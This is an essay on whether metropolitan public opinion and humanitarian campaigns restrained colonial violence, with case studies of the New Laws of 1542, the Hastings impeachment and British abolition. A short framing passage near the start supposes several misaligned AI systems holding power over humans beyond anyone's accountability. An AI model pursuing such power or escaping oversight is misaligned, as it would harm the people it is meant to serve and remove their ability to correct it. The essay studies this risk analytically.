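# Public opinion and humanitarian campaigns as restraints on colonial violence, and whether rival AI systems would face any

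## How people at home could restrain violence in a colony

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, about a dozen states, most of them European, conquered and governed territories overseas. Their governors, soldiers, settlers and trading companies killed, enslaved and dispossessed many of the people who lived there. Some people in the conquering countries objected in sermons, petitions and pamphlets, and urged their parliaments to hold inquiries. Others applauded the violence, and probably most gave it little thought. Historians disagree about how much the objectors achieved.

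The metropole is the colonising country. Its home public is the people there whose votes, money, labour or esteem the rulers need. The agent on the spot is the governor, officer, settler or company employee who commits or orders the violence in the colony. Historians of the British Empire usually write "man on the spot". *British Colonial Violence in Perak, Sierra Leone and the Sudan*, a thesis that uses the term, examines how dealings between London and the periphery led to more extreme violence. In a settler colony, immigrants from the metropole take the land and become the local political majority or ruling group. A concession company is a private firm with exclusive rights to a territory's products, often with power to tax and police its people. Lowes and Montero write in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that all the colonial powers granted such concessions. They describe companies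 with their own militias forcing people to collect rubber as a tax in the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium.

The home public mattered partly because so few other outsiders had any influence over a colony. *The Late Colonial State Revisited* sets out a stereotype of the colonial state in which the colony had effectively no contact with any external influence except its metropole. That stereotype comes mostly from sub-Saharan Africa, and colonies before 1939 varied enormously. But it fits the usual situation of a villager with a complaint against a district officer, whose superiors answered, if to anyone, to people thousands of miles away.

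People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend and would reject, often compare humanity's position under such systems to that of a colonised people. Colonised peoples sometimes had allies inside the colonising country. If several misaligned systems with different aims held power over humans, could anything find out what they did and hold them to account, as a home public sometimes could with a colonial ministry? To answer that, one first needs to know when and how home publics restrained colonial violence.

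### From the colony to the capital and back

Opposition at home can reduce violence in a colony only if six things happen: (1) news of the violence reaches home; (2) people there believe it and care; (3) they organise; (4) their government has something to lose by ignoring them; (5) the government can command the agent in the colony; and (6) the agent obeys.

For most of the period, news crossed the ocean slowly. In February 1843 Sir Charles Napier, a major general of the British East India Company, conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, on his own authority. In the main battle, 63 on his side died and the other side suffered as many as 6,000 casualties. According to *Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson 2025), a study of conquests that governments at home did not order, no telegraph line connected Britain with India until 1870, so London learned of the war only when it was over. Faster messages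 later removed the delay, but the officials with the most reason to hide the records still held them. As Britain gave up its colonies, a Colonial Office directive of 1961 singled out papers that "might embarrass Her Majesty's Government". According to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, about 20,000 such files ended up at Hanslope Park, a government site in England, and officials destroyed many more on the spot. The surviving files have been reaching the public since 2011, and historians mostly judge the revelations incremental, either because much was already known or because the worst papers had been burned.

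If people at home already knew a good deal about the violence, the problem was that they did not believe the reports or did not care enough. Historians have offered many explanations for the apparent lack of outrage in Britain at torture and other atrocities in its empire after 1945, according to an essay from the American Academy in Berlin. The simplest reason for a lack of concern is that people at home see the agent as one of their own and the victims as savages or rebels, and so disbelieve the report or approve of what it describes. Elections do not solve this problem. In *Democratic Militarism*, which sets out to explain when voters will support belligerence abroad, Caverley counts democracies as taking part in 30 of the 69 new conflicts of 2000–2009 (43 per cent), compared with less than 15 per cent of new international military interventions between 1960 and 1989. There were more democracies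 in the later period, so the rise is weak evidence that voters became more willing to fight, but the later figure is high enough to show that having voters does not prevent a state from fighting.

Those who do care need not be a majority. Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, argues that a democracy loses a small war at home when a critical minority moves the contest from the battlefield to the marketplace of ideas. His cases include France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon. But a minority needs time to recruit members, raise money and find a newspaper to support it. Quiggin (2004), in a discussion that borrows Merom's title, observes that a state can usually finish a very small war before opposition has time to form and solidify. For example, troops can burn villages for two weeks and return to barracks before anyone at home has organised a public meeting.

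Even if people organise, their government may not need anything from them. Merom's argument rests on what he calls instrumental dependence: the state needs its citizens to serve as soldiers and pay for its wars, so it has to keep their consent. Arreguín-Toft, reviewing the book in 2005, quotes his thesis that democracies fail because they find it "extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence". Quiggin replies that this dependence mostly disappears when the war is small enough. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 with spare capacity in its professional forces and without any special authorisation of funds. Much colonial violence was similarly small, carried out by a few companies of soldiers, many of them local recruits, and funded from the colony's own revenue. Merom's theory probably explains the Algerian war better than it explains the hundreds of minor expeditions that never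 needed a vote.

A government with something to lose may still lack the power to order an end to the violence. Several British settler colonies gained responsible government in the nineteenth century, which made their ministers answerable to the settlers' own parliament instead of London. The voters were often the people taking the land. Elsewhere, ministers kept their authority, but their agent's actions had already changed their options. Robert Peel, the prime minister, privately called the seizure of Sind "unconscionable folly", and the East India Company's directors passed a resolution calling for the territory's return, but Britain kept it. William Gladstone, who sat in the cabinet, recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". Anderson repeatedly finds the same pressures: the government cannot recover what the conquest has cost, its honour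 is at stake, and people at home press it to stand by its own men, however insubordinate they have been. Public opinion at home can therefore stop a government from restraining its agent.

The agent may also disobey. Anderson coded 258 cases of territorial expansion by the great powers between 1816 and 2014 and found that nearly one in four began without the capital's authorisation. Such seizures were significantly more common in places without a telegraph connection, even after he controlled for the date, the distance from the capital and the type of regime. But a telegraph connection did not guarantee control. Japan's Kwantung Army invaded Manchuria in 1931 without permission from Tokyo, and Anderson attributes this loss of control to the army's independence from civilian government. One Japanese prime minister lost office over the invasion, assassins later killed another, and Japan kept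 the territory. When capitals did repudiate a conquest, it was usually because they feared another power. The poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the port of Fiume with the help of much of the Italian military, and opinion in Italy was largely on his side. Italy's leaders still gave up the port because they worried about France, Britain and above all the United States.

These figures count successful seizures of land, so they are only a rough guide to how often officials disobeyed orders about violence. A governor could respect every border and still flog and shoot people at will. Ministers could also use the figures as an excuse, but Anderson insists that a capital that keeps the territory shares the responsibility, since it could have refused it. We have to ask whether a government tried to control an official before accepting its claim that it could not.

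### Why a ruler would listen

One reason to heed a public is self-interest. Write *p* for the chance that the violence comes to light, *q* for the chance that the public then acts effectively, *L* for what the actor would lose if it did, and *B* for what the violence brings. The actor has an incentive to hold back when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can clear a valley by force and gain land worth £100,000. The news has a 50 per cent chance of reaching home. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that the public makes the government revoke the company's charter, which is worth £600,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × £600,000, or £60,000, so a company that cares only about money clears the valley. If a missionary there writes letters to the newspapers and raises the chance of the news reaching home to 90 per cent, the expected loss becomes £108,000,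 which is narrowly enough to make the company hold back. But if the price of the local crop then rises and the valley is worth £150,000, the company clears it despite the missionary.

The condition has to hold for whoever makes the decision. If a massacre might lose a minister an election but earn the officer who ordered it a promotion, the minister has reason for restraint, while the officer has none unless the minister can pass some of the loss on to him. If the public applauds the violence, *L* is negative, so discovery brings a reward and better reporting from the colony makes violence more attractive. The inequality describes deterrence before the event. Once the violence is public, *p* is 1, and campaigners can change only the likelihood and size of the penalty.

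The other reason is that the rulers share the public's scruples and would hold back even if nobody could find out. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, make this distinction in general terms. Under a "logic of anticipated consequences" people choose by weighing results against their preferences, and under a "logic of appropriateness" they follow rules that fit their sense of who they are. The two can look identical from outside for years, but they lead to different behavior when restraint would mean giving up a lot.

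Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade is the standard example of a country accepting heavy losses to restrain violence. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that some 5,000 Britons died and that the campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Most of that money was lost through trade that Britain gave up, and very little was spent on patrols. It is hard to find a material interest that would outweigh these losses. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on whether to end the patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for keeping them. The writer says he ordinarily looks for interest behind political action, which makes his account more credible.

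Even here, the activists needed political leverage as well as conviction. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they cared less about foreigners than about rooting out corruption in English society, and that they got their way at several points through what the paper calls a "saintly logroll", because the balance of power at home forced a mainstream faction to bargain with them. The activists acted on their scruples, while the politicians acted because they needed the activists' support. Many campaigns, where they worked at all, probably relied on a similar mix of motives, so it is useful to ask how long a given minister would have held out if the activists had given up.

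Sincere feeling does not always favour restraint either. Before marching on Sind, Napier wrote in his journal that Britain had no right to seize it, but that doing so would be a "very advantageous, useful, humane piece of rascality".

### Four tests for every campaign

For each campaign and inquiry, we ask whether policy changed, whether anyone was punished, whether the violence decreased, and whether the campaign caused the decrease.

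Whether policy changed and whether violence fell are separate questions, because a new law in the capital may change little in a village. When Belgium took over the Congo from Leopold in 1908, officials proclaimed a break with the past, but E. D. Morel, a leading critic of the old regime, saw "no change whatsoever", according to Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber*. Punishment also needs a separate test because it is the part of *L* that the next governor can see. He learns something quite different from seeing an official recalled with a pension than from seeing one sent to prison.

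It is often hardest to establish whether violence fell. Campaigners generate reports, so a successful campaign can make a colony look worse while it is getting better. Sikkink (2018), in *The Information Paradox*, describes a related problem in modern advocacy, where effective information work can make people think the advocacy has failed. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that violence has ended because the campaign has disbanded and the reports have stopped.

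There has been less research on causes than one might expect. As late as 1999, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink wrote in *The Power of Human Rights* that few scholars had demonstrated the actual impact of international norms on domestic politics. Researchers need to check three rival explanations in each case of colonial violence.

The most familiar alternative explanation is that the violence stopped because it was no longer profitable. Historians can test this explanation and sometimes reject it. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline when Britain turned against it, but Kaufmann and Pape report that scholars now regard this "decline thesis" as discredited. Another possibility is that the resource ran out. If a company has stripped a district of everything it came for, the beatings may end without any public pressure at home. Historians can test this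 by checking when the violence ended and by comparing the district with others where the resource lasted or where no campaigner ever went.

The effect of resistance by the colonised is harder to separate from that of opinion at home, because resistance often works through the home public. On Quiggin's reading of Merom, a democracy loses a small war because the other side fights hard enough to make the state commit more, until it begins to need its citizens' consent. A campaign at home may then get the credit for a success that resistance made possible. In such a case resistance and opinion at home are each part of the cause, and the fair test is whether the violence would have fallen as far, or as soon, if one of them had been missing.

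## The first campaigns, over Spanish America and Bengal, 1511–1795

In December 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, told a congregation of Spanish colonists that they were living in mortal sin because of how they treated the island's people. The colonists demanded a retraction, the Dominicans refused, and both sides sent spokesmen to King Ferdinand in Spain. The Laws of Burgos, which followed in December 1512, regulated native labour and required the colonists to teach their workers Christianity, but left the workers under the colonists' control.

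That control rested on the encomienda, a royal grant that gave a colonist (the encomendero) the tribute and labour of a group of native people, whom he was supposed to protect and convert. According to *Encomienda and Hacienda*, a study of how the great Spanish American estates developed, North American scholars have generally seen it as mainly a right to collect tribute, even though the holders also took labour. It differed from slavery because the Crown restricted the encomendero's power to bequeath, trade or relocate the people in his grant, though this difference may have meant little to a man working in an encomendero's mine.

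Bartolomé de las Casas held an encomienda himself before he gave it up, became a Dominican and spent about fifty years arguing against the system. In 1542 he described the colonists' massacres to a royal council, in an account he later published as *A Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*. He had to persuade only a tiny public at home. Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson and successor, wrote in the preamble to the laws of that year that he had heard prelates, knights and clergy argue the matter. Friars had influence over him because kings confessed to priests and Spain based its title to the Americas on a papal grant for spreading the faith. Nobody tried to organise ordinary Spaniards, and mass petitioning came much later, with the British campaigns against the slave trade.

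### What the New Laws forbade

The New Laws of November 1542 banned the enslavement of native people for any reason, including war and rebellion. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, orders the audiencias, the royal courts in the colonies, to free any native slave whose holder could not prove a legal title, and to use money from fines to hire advocates for the slaves. Colonists could no longer make native people carry loads unpaid or against their will. Anyone who took a free native to the pearl fisheries, where many divers had died, faced execution. If the deaths of the remaining slaves there proved unavoidable, the fishing was to stop. Some of those slaves were African, and the laws did not free them.

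Officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals had to give up their encomiendas at once. The laws also named colonists in Mexico who held too many people, including the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado. But the clause that most threatened ordinary encomenderos forbade new grants and returned each existing one to the Crown when its holder died, though his widow and children might receive a pension.

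The Crown had its own reasons to want this. Families that passed encomiendas from father to son would become hereditary lords with their own vassals, an ocean away from the king. The Sourcebook's introduction describes a conflict between "feudalists", who wanted to reproduce the society of the Old World, and "regalists", who wanted to preserve royal power. Each encomienda that reverted to the Crown would also bring its tribute to the treasury.

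Scholars dispute how far money explains the policy. Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery?*, argues that the restrictions on encomenderos cost the Crown revenue. A colonist who can neither sell his workers nor leave them to his children has less reason to keep them alive, so he uses them up faster. A ban on moving them also keeps them in places where their labour earns little. On this reasoning, the inheritance clause of 1542 might have made some encomenderos more brutal. Yeager concludes that the Crown accepted the loss to secure its rule and because it had an ideological bias against slavery. A reply in the same journal, *Government, taxation, coercion, and ideology* (1998), finds conceptual and empirical weaknesses in his analysis that cast doubt on his conclusions. In 1542 the king's conscience and his security both favoured the laws, so their passage cannot show which mattered more.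 Events in Peru are better evidence, because the laws endangered his hold on the colony there.

### Revolt, repeal and the debate at Valladolid

Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy of Peru, took office in May 1544 and began enforcing the laws. The encomenderos rose against him under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of Peru's conqueror. In Mexico, royal officials saw the danger and suspended the most hated clauses. Settlers there sent delegates to ask Charles for repeal, and the heads of the main religious orders, including the Dominicans, supported them. In October 1545 Charles repealed the inheritance clause. Pizarro's army killed Núñez Vela in battle near Quito the following January, almost certainly before news of the repeal had arrived.

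Charles's next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, used the repeal and an offer of pardons to draw away Pizarro's supporters, then defeated and executed him in 1548. La Gasca distributed encomiendas to colonists who had come over to the king. The Crown punished the leading rebels for treason, but men who had worked native people to death could keep their grants if they had sided with the king. Governors and settlers would have learned from this that they could abuse native people fairly safely as long as they did not defy the king.

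The king kept the ban on enslavement, and the Crown continued to refuse the colonists permanent ownership of their encomiendas. Philip II needed money and considered selling permanent ownership to the encomenderos of Peru. Las Casas and another Dominican, who had evidently learned to appeal to the king's financial interest as well as his conscience, presented a rival bid from native lords there. In 1560 the lords offered to pay 100,000 ducats more than whatever the Spaniards offered.

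In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel of theologians and jurists had considered whether they were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued before the panel in Valladolid that native Americans were natural inferiors whom Spain could rightly subdue by force to end idolatry and human sacrifice, protect the victims and prepare the way for preaching. Las Casas replied that they were rational and free, and that Christians could bring them to the faith only by peaceful persuasion. The judges issued no clear verdict, and each man claimed to have won. Expeditions resumed, but Philip's ordinances of 1573 told his subjects to speak of "pacification" instead of "conquest", which suggests that Las Casas had influenced at least the official vocabulary.

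It is hard to tell how much life improved for native people. Their numbers went on falling for decades, mainly because of disease, so population totals are a poor measure of how colonists treated them. According to *Coerced Labor and Free Peasantry* (Pastore 1990), Spanish enslavement had contributed to depopulation in Paraguay, which led the Crown to outlaw native slavery and replace it in the mid-sixteenth century with two versions of the encomienda, "a form of serfdom". In 1549 the Crown told encomenderos to stop taking labour in place of tribute, but its own officials then ran compulsory labour drafts for mines and farms. Historians of Mexico have found coercion even in legally free work. In 1608 the Crown again allowed colonists to enslave native rebels, this time in Chile.

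Legal slavery did shrink, and the friars probably deserve part of the credit. Charles had reason to prevent hereditary lordships even without Las Casas's advice, but he did not need to free slaves or threaten to close the pearl fisheries to do so. He had some interest in those measures too, because he wanted living taxpayers. The friars' influence seems to have been greatest where the Crown gave up little by meeting their demands, and it failed when the colonists took up arms.

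### The East India Company before Parliament

In 1765 the East India Company, a London trading company with a royal charter and its own army, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Famine struck in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the Company's directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that the Company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Some historians now think far fewer people died, but they don't dispute that the Company kept collecting taxes during the famine.

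British newspapers reported the famine, but Parliament imposed controls only when the Company was running out of money. *In Defence of Intrinsic Human Rights* (Monaghan, 2011) recounts that the Company could not pay the £1.5 million it owed the government, so Parliament lent it £1.4 million and demanded some control in return. Many people in Britain already resented the "nabobs", Company men who came home rich and, according to their critics, bought seats in Parliament and married into the landed nobility. This resentment was largely about what Indian money was doing to Britain, and it probably turned more people against the Company than the suffering in Bengal did.

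In 1772 the House of Commons appointed a select committee under General John Burgoyne to take evidence. The committee admitted at the start of its *Report from the Select Committee* (1773) that it could not get through the material, even with the utmost diligence. The committee's main target was Robert Clive, who had installed a puppet ruler in Bengal and made a fortune from it. Clive told the committee that he was astonished at his own moderation, considering what he could have taken.

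Burgoyne moved resolutions against Clive in May 1773, and the British Library still has the list among Clive's papers. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay explains in his *Critical and Historical Essays* that ministers took different sides because the government had not made the matter its own, and that the attorney-general was among Clive's attackers. The Commons accepted that Clive had received £234,000 but refused to add that he had abused his powers. It instead resolved that he had done his country great and meritorious service, and he kept the money.

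The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general for Bengal, a council that could outvote him and a Supreme Court in Calcutta that could try Europeans. It worked badly. Hastings, the first governor-general, spent years fighting a hostile majority on the council led by Philip Francis, whom London had sent out. In 1775 an Indian official, Maharaja Nandakumar, told the council that Hastings had improperly accepted presents. Nandakumar soon faced a charge of forgery. The new court convicted him under English law and hanged him, though forgery was a minor offence in Bengal. Monaghan reports the historian Lucy Sutherland's finding that Hastings's Indian friends brought the case to a head for political reasons, though Hastings probably did not revive it. Parliament had created the court to curb the Company, but its execution of a man who had accused the governor-general of corruption gave other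 Indians with evidence good reason to keep quiet.

Ministers also struggled to remove Hastings. They and the Company's directors tried in 1776 and 1782, when the Commons also called for his recall, but his allies among the shareholders blocked both attempts. In 1783 the coalition government of Charles James Fox and Lord North proposed to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. George III pressed the House of Lords to defeat the bill and dismissed the ministry. About 200 public petitions then supported the king and his new prime minister, William Pitt. The petitioners were mostly worried about Fox's power and the patronage he might gain, but they helped to defeat the strongest plan for controlling the Company. Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 set up a government Board of Control and ended the shareholders' power to protect Hastings, who resigned partly for that reason.

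### The trial of Warren Hastings

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of parliament who had drafted the failed bill, now turned to impeachment, in which the Commons accuses a public official and the Lords judges him. He believed that Indians had a right to be governed for their own benefit, wherever their rulers came from. *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 09* lists his many charges, including corrupt contracts and presents. Two of the charges became central to the case.

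One charge against Hastings concerned Chait Singh, the ruler of Benares, who had agreed to make regular payments to the Company. Hastings needed money for his wars, so he demanded more, along with cavalry. He then imposed a large fine and arrested Chait Singh in 1781, which set off an uprising. Hastings argued that Chait Singh was only a zamindar, a landholder who collected revenue for the Company and owed it help in a crisis. Burke's side regarded him as a prince whose agreement Hastings had broken.

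The other concerned the Begums of Oudh, the mother and grandmother of a neighbouring ruler. Hastings wanted to recover the ruler's debts from their treasure. Macaulay's *Warren Hastings* (1841) tells how two of the Begums' elderly servants were held in irons and begged to walk in the prison garden. The officer guarding them said they could not escape even without the irons. His superiors refused all relief and sent the two men to Lucknow to be tortured.

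Burke's party was in opposition, so he needed Pitt's votes. In 1786 Pitt surprised most people by supporting the Benares charge, on the grounds that the fine was excessive, and it passed by 119 to 79. The charge over the Begums passed by 175 to 68 the next year. Historians still argue over whether Pitt acted on principle or was glad to keep the opposition's best speaker occupied for years. Burke's allies also had mixed motives. Fox wanted to embarrass Pitt, and the playwright Richard Sheridan later admitted to Hastings that he had led the attack over the Begums for political advancement. The campaigners against the slave trade later relied on similar alliances.

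Hastings's trial opened in February 1788 before a fashionable crowd, and the Lords gave judgment on 23 April 1795. Only 29 peers voted. Six found him guilty on the charges about Chait Singh and the Begums, and fewer did so on the others. The peers unanimously cleared him of some charges. The Freemasons' Magazine reported that they spent little more than an hour and a half in the hall that day.

Macaulay thought the acquittal was certain once the Lords adopted the ordinary courts' rules of evidence, which excluded much of what was known about acts committed years earlier and thousands of miles away. He also thought a tribunal sitting six days a week could have finished the trial in under three months. Public feeling had meanwhile swung from strongly against Hastings to strongly in his favour. Hastings used the press, which the prosecutors neglected, and every ship from India brought more of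 his admirers. His friends in Bengal also sent home addresses of praise from Indians. Macaulay gave these little weight, because an English official could easily get people under his power to sign a tribute to the most odious ruler. When people in London heard that the inhabitants of Benares had built Hastings a temple, Burke replied that they also built temples to the gods of smallpox and murder.

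### What the trial changed

Conor Cruise O'Brien, a biographer of Burke, claimed that the impeachment "resulted in solid benefits for the people of India". The best argument for this is that a trial can deter even if it ends in acquittal. Hastings spent seven years as a defendant, ran up legal costs of about £71,000 and never held office again. Monaghan thinks Burke's attack on Hastings was mistaken, but still considers it very important that Parliament forced so powerful a man to account for himself in public. However, later governors could also see that Hastings had support within the Company. *The debates at the East India House* records that in 1795 shareholders pressed the Company to pay his legal costs and grant him an annuity "as a reward for his services". He eventually received £4,000 a year.

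The dates fit O'Brien's claim poorly. The India Act came four years before the trial opened, and Lord Cornwallis, who succeeded Hastings, took office in 1786. Cornwallis raised officials' salaries and restricted their private trade, which probably did more than Burke's speeches to reduce plunder by individuals. The long parliamentary quarrel over India may well have encouraged those reforms, but the impeachment came too late to have caused most of them.

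Hastings's ordeal may have frightened later governors, but it did not stop them from waging war, and conquest increased. The 1784 act had declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the nation's honour, yet Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, seized far more territory than Hastings had. In 1808 the Commons debated his conduct in the Carnatic, a region of southern India. In Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member complains that ministers kept voting with "willing majorities" without giving their reasons. Parliament never impeached Wellesley.

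The trial arguably also made the empire more respectable. Burke wanted Britain to govern India well, not to leave it, and by that standard good government could justify staying. He also held Hastings personally responsible for everything that happened in British India, so an acquittal could seem to clear the East India Company as well. Within a few years, as Monaghan notes, the British were taking pride in what Hastings had achieved. This argument is plausible, but it may exaggerate the trial's effect, since the historian Maya Jasanoff, whom Monaghan cites, thinks the public had already come to accept British rule in the 1780s. Hastings's own standing clearly improved. When he came to the Commons as an old man to give evidence about India, the members rose to their feet, an honour they almost never gave to anyone outside the royal family.

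## The British campaigns against the slave trade and slavery, 1787–1867

In 1788, as the Lords began to hear the case against Hastings, 102 petitions asked Parliament to act against the Atlantic slave trade. British ships carried 52 per cent of the Africans transported between 1791 and 1805, most of them to Caribbean sugar plantations. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The Royal Navy kept chasing other countries' slave ships until the last large market, Cuba, closed in 1867.

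Kaufmann and Pape report that the British public thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but that hardly anyone demanded action before the early 1780s. People read accounts of the trade, were horrified and did nothing. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* has studied this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. Britain's loss of its American colonies in 1783 helped prompt action, because many devout people took the defeat as God's punishment for the nation's sins.

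### How the campaign worked

Twelve men founded a committee against the slave trade in London in May 1787. Nine were Quakers, a small Protestant sect whose meetings around the country already corresponded with one another, so the committee had money and a way to distribute pamphlets. But politicians tended to suspect Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) of wanting wider reforms, so the committee put forward Anglicans as its public leaders. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence, and William Wilberforce, the MP for Yorkshire, led the campaign in the House of Commons. The committee campaigned only against the trade, expecting that planters who could not buy new slaves would have to keep the existing ones alive.

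Clarkson went from port to port interviewing sailors and ships' surgeons. In a Liverpool shop he bought shackles, thumbscrews and an instrument for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. Defenders of the trade said that it trained seamen for the navy, so he also went through ships' crew lists. He found that about a fifth of the crew died on a typical slaving voyage, which gave even people who cared nothing for Africans a reason to object to the trade.

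His visit to Plymouth in November 1788 led to the campaign's best-known image. According to Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, the town's new committee used a description of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes* from parliamentary hearings to make a diagram of captives packed between the decks. The London committee soon reproduced the diagram.

Formerly enslaved writers also gave the public their testimony. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom in 1766, published *The Interesting Narrative* in 1789 and toured Britain and Ireland selling it, and it went through nine editions in five years. In 1792 two London newspapers claimed that he had been born in the Caribbean and had made up his African childhood. Scholars have since reopened the question, because a baptismal record and a ship's muster roll both give his birthplace as Carolina, but nobody doubts that he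 had been a slave. In 1783 he had told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown about 130 Africans overboard and whose owners had then claimed insurance for them.

The Commons rejected Wilberforce's first bill in 1791 by 163 to 88, and some supporters began boycotting sugar. According to one pamphlet, a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Clarkson thought about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. Women could not vote and took little part in the early petitions, but they often decided what a household bought. The boycott probably did more to recruit supporters than to hurt planters, since a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had cut the world's supply and sugar prices were rising.

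Petitions put the most direct pressure on Parliament. In Plymouth, local men signed a formal request for the mayor to call a public meeting, which then approved the petition. Organisers planned these meetings carefully. In 1825 one advised a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first, to draft the resolutions and settle who would do what in public.

| Year | Main demand | Petitions | Signatures |
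|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | 102 | probably over 60,000 |
| 1792 | End the British slave trade | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1814 | Make the peace treaties ban the foreign slave trade | about 800 | about 750,000 |
| 1833 | Free the slaves in British colonies | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

These are mostly Kaufmann and Pape's figures. The publisher of Oldfield's *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (1998) gives a rounder figure of 400,000 signatures for 1792. By either count, almost a fifth of adult men signed that year, and contemporaries noticed that the signatories outnumbered the voters who had elected Parliament. The 1814 total is less impressive than it looks because, as Huzzey points out, the main target was the French slave trade, and even Caribbean slave owners could support a ban on their competitors' supply of labour.

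In 1833 a critic calculated that the average anti-slavery petition had only about 260 names, roughly as many as a chapel congregation, and concluded that the organisers had manufactured the appearance of public feeling. They had certainly organised the petitions, but a congregation that signed together might also vote together, and that would have worried a member of parliament more than spontaneous enthusiasm.

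Some members of the public also petitioned in support of the slave trade. In Liverpool, where thousands of jobs depended on it, journeymen carpenters talked in 1792 of pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended, according to a letter from the mayor cited in *The Breakthrough 1787–92*.

### Fifteen years of delay and the Act of 1807

In April 1792 the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the slave trade, but only after Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had inserted the word "gradually". The Lords then shelved the question. Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) mentions a lack of agreement in the cabinet among the reasons historians have offered for the long delay.

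The rising in Saint-Domingue, which began in August 1791, made the campaigners' task harder. It destroyed the richest slave colony in the world and let planters say that talk of abolition led to massacre. Then France executed its king, went to war with Britain and abolished slavery, so abolition began to look like a revolutionary idea. Wilberforce's abolition bill failed by only four votes in 1796, but Parliament kept rejecting his proposals for years afterwards.

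The revolt later helped him. Britain had invaded Saint-Domingue in 1793 to take the colony and preserve slavery there, and lost more than 12,000 soldiers, mostly to disease. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802 but failed to reconquer Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. The renewed war with France made Britain and Haiti allies in practice, as Blackburn notes in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, so a British conservative could now oppose the slave trade on patriotic grounds.

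When William Pitt died in 1806, a coalition in favour of abolition took office under Lord Grenville. It first banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign and recently captured colonies, presenting the ban as a war measure. In 1807 it banned the whole slave trade. The Lords passed the bill by 100 to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16. Wilberforce's committed followers, whom opponents mockingly called the Saints, had only about thirty votes in the Commons, so most of the votes for the bill there came from members who had other causes.

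There was no mass petition in 1807. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* concludes that abolition succeeded because of its supporters in Parliament, not popular support. Kaufmann and Pape give the public a larger role. They argue that conservatives who had banned meetings and arrested reformers needed to look responsive, and that ending the slave trade was a safer concession than letting more people vote. On this account, the petitions of 1792 made the cause popular, and politicians used that popularity fifteen years later. This account also explains why the vote was so lopsided once ministers backed the bill.

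### The revolts and the Act of 1833

The ban on importing slaves did not make planters treat the people they held better, as campaigners had hoped. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834, partly because deaths still exceeded births on many sugar estates. In 1823 abolitionists led by Thomas Fowell Buxton began a second campaign, for gradual emancipation. Buxton later took up the treatment of indigenous peoples in the settler colonies. The government proposed milder rules on punishment but left their adoption to the colonial assemblies, which mostly refused.

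That August more than 10,000 slaves rose in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, after hearing rumours that the king had freed them and that their masters were hiding it. They killed two or three white people. Soldiers and executioners killed some 200 or more of the rebels. A court martial sentenced to death John Smith, a missionary who had preached to the slaves, and he died in prison before news of a royal reprieve arrived. British congregations had heard for decades about slaves dying, and now they heard that one of their own clergymen had died.

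At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rose in revolt, led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The rebels killed 14 white people, and the authorities killed over 500 slaves, most of them by execution after the fighting. Planter-led militias burned Baptist and Methodist chapels, and missionaries who fled to Britain described these events to packed meetings. The revolt also frightened officials, who had to consider the cost of suppressing another. The rebels may therefore have done as much as the petitioners to bring emancipation forward, though they needed a British public that sided with the missionaries and their congregations. The much bloodier revolt in Saint-Domingue had at first set the British campaign back.

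The Reform Act of 1832 gave more middle-class men the vote, and Dissenters became about 21 per cent of the electorate. Anti-slavery societies published lists of which candidates had pledged to support emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 of those who had. The planters' core group in the Commons shrank to fewer than twenty MPs.

Even so, the government at first proposed that freed slaves should work for their old masters for twelve years as "apprentices". Buxton's attempt to shorten this failed by 158 votes to 151, but ministers then reduced the term to six years for field workers and four for others. Parliament also paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual revenue according to the historian Alan Lester, and paid the slaves nothing. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person, but wealthy members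 of Parliament did not want a precedent for taking property without compensation. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to free more than 800,000 people.

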